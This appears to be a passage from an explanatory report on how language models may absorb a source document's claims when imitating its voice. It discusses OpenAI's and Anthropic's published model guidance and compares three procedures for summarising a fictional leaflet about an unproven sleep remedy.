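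Models evidently can't learn which side to trust from a warning about conflict. When gpt-oss-20b first rated the trustworthiness of each page, its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Source labels aren't a complete answer either, since repetition easily outweighed them in the tests by Schuster and colleagues.

### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values that begin with "faithfulness to human intent" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The company also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, which gives a model more freedom over how it sounds. The model must still be honest, which includes being truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

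The 2025 version gave quoted text and tool output no authority by default, and the new one keeps a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply. A new part, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, not whether a document is right. An earlier change is more relevant to credulity. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), such as the assumption in "Why does sollow root work so well?" that the root works well.

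In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. Writing a sales pitch for a remedy with no evidence behind it may well be a difficult case.

Anthropic's constitution has a rule that separates voice from belief in role-play, based on the distinction between sincere and performative assertions. Claude can write the shopkeeper's pitch, or play the shopkeeper, without lying, because the user knows the words aren't Claude's own view. If the user then steps out of the role-play and asks whether the root works, Claude's answer is a sincere assertion and has to be honest.

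The rule is harder to apply when someone other than the user reads the text. A user who requested a pitch knows it is a performance, but a customer who reads it on a shop's website may not. The constitution also doesn't cover all of Anthropic's models, as some specialised ones "don't fully fit this constitution".

Both documents describe goals that a model can fall short of. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Spec "a north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

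### Three ways to summarise the leaflet

Suppose a user wants a summary of the sollow root leaflet in the leaflet's own cheerful voice.

When a user asks a model to imitate a source document's voice directly, the model might write, "Bedtime blues? Meet sollow root, and nod off in half the time!" The model chooses the content and the voice together, and the result doesn't show whether the model is endorsing the claim or only performing it.

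In imitation with attribution, the user also asks the summary to credit every claim to the makers and mention any missing evidence. The model might write, "Bedtime blues? The makers of sollow root promise you'll nod off in half the time, though they haven't shared a shred of proof!" The verb "promise" leaves open whether the claim is true, whereas "discovered" would imply that it is.

One approach is to have the model write a neutral draft and restyle it afterwards. The model first lists the leaflet's claims, who makes them and what evidence they offer: "The makers claim that sollow root halves the time it takes to fall asleep. The leaflet cites no evidence." It then concludes that the leaflet alone is no reason to believe the claim. A separate request for a cheerful version includes this draft but not the leaflet. Finally, someone compares the cheerful version with the draft, claim by claim.

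| Procedure | Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | Write in the leaflet's voice | Evidence: new replies adopted an assigned style 76% to 80% of the time |
| Direct imitation | Rely on readers to recognise a sales pitch | Judgement |
| Imitation with attribution | Tell the model to credit the makers | Weak evidence: detailed prompts had mixed results, and styles made models neglect other rules |
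| Imitation with attribution | Expect the credit to make readers cautious | Judgement |
| Neutral draft | List the claims and their evidence in plain language | Judgement |
| Neutral draft | Give a verdict before any styling | Indirect evidence from medical abstracts and TruthfulQA |
| Neutral draft | Restyle the finished draft | Evidence: 93% to 97% of restyled replies kept their content |
| Neutral draft | Leave the leaflet out of the restyling request | Judgement |
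| Neutral draft | Compare the result with the draft | Judgement, though paraphrases change certainty often enough to justify it |

The evidence for having a model give its verdict before writing in a document's voice is indirect. Yun and colleagues had models look for spin before rating a treatment, and Liu and colleagues had them examine conflicts before answering again, but neither study had the models write styled text afterward. It is a reasonable guess that the same approach would help keep a source's beliefs out of a sales summary.

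Attributing claims to their source protects the reader more clearly than it protects the model. In the training experiments by Wu and colleagues, attributing thoughts to another person gave the model only limited protection. Reading a leaflet influences a model much less than training does, but attributing the leaflet's claims to its makers does not guarantee that the model has not adopted them.

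The neutral draft is the best choice when accuracy matters, but plain language doesn't remove slant, as the simple explanations of spun abstracts showed. The sollow root leaflet is an easy case because it offers no evidence. A leaflet that cited one favourable trial and omitted nine unfavourable ones could lead to a sober, accurate but badly misleading draft, and the problem could be found only by checking other sources.

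The restyling step may itself drop caveats. Doan and colleagues' software protects quotations, code, web addresses and numbers in users' messages. A check of that kind would not notice if a rewriter dropped "The leaflet cites no evidence", which is the sentence most likely to be cut from a cheerful advertisement. A developer could protect caveats too, but the check would then reject more rewrites.

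The order of the steps also affects what could influence the verdict. In the neutral draft procedure, the model judges the claim before it writes anything cheerful, so its own imitation can't have made it credulous, but what it inferred about the author from the leaflet could still affect its judgement. An experimenter could test whether writing the cheerful summary matters by asking for the verdict before it in half of the runs and after it in the other half. If the model trusts the root more when the verdict comes last, writing the summary made the difference. Showing that the cheerful voice was responsible would also require a comparison with a flat summary of the same claims.
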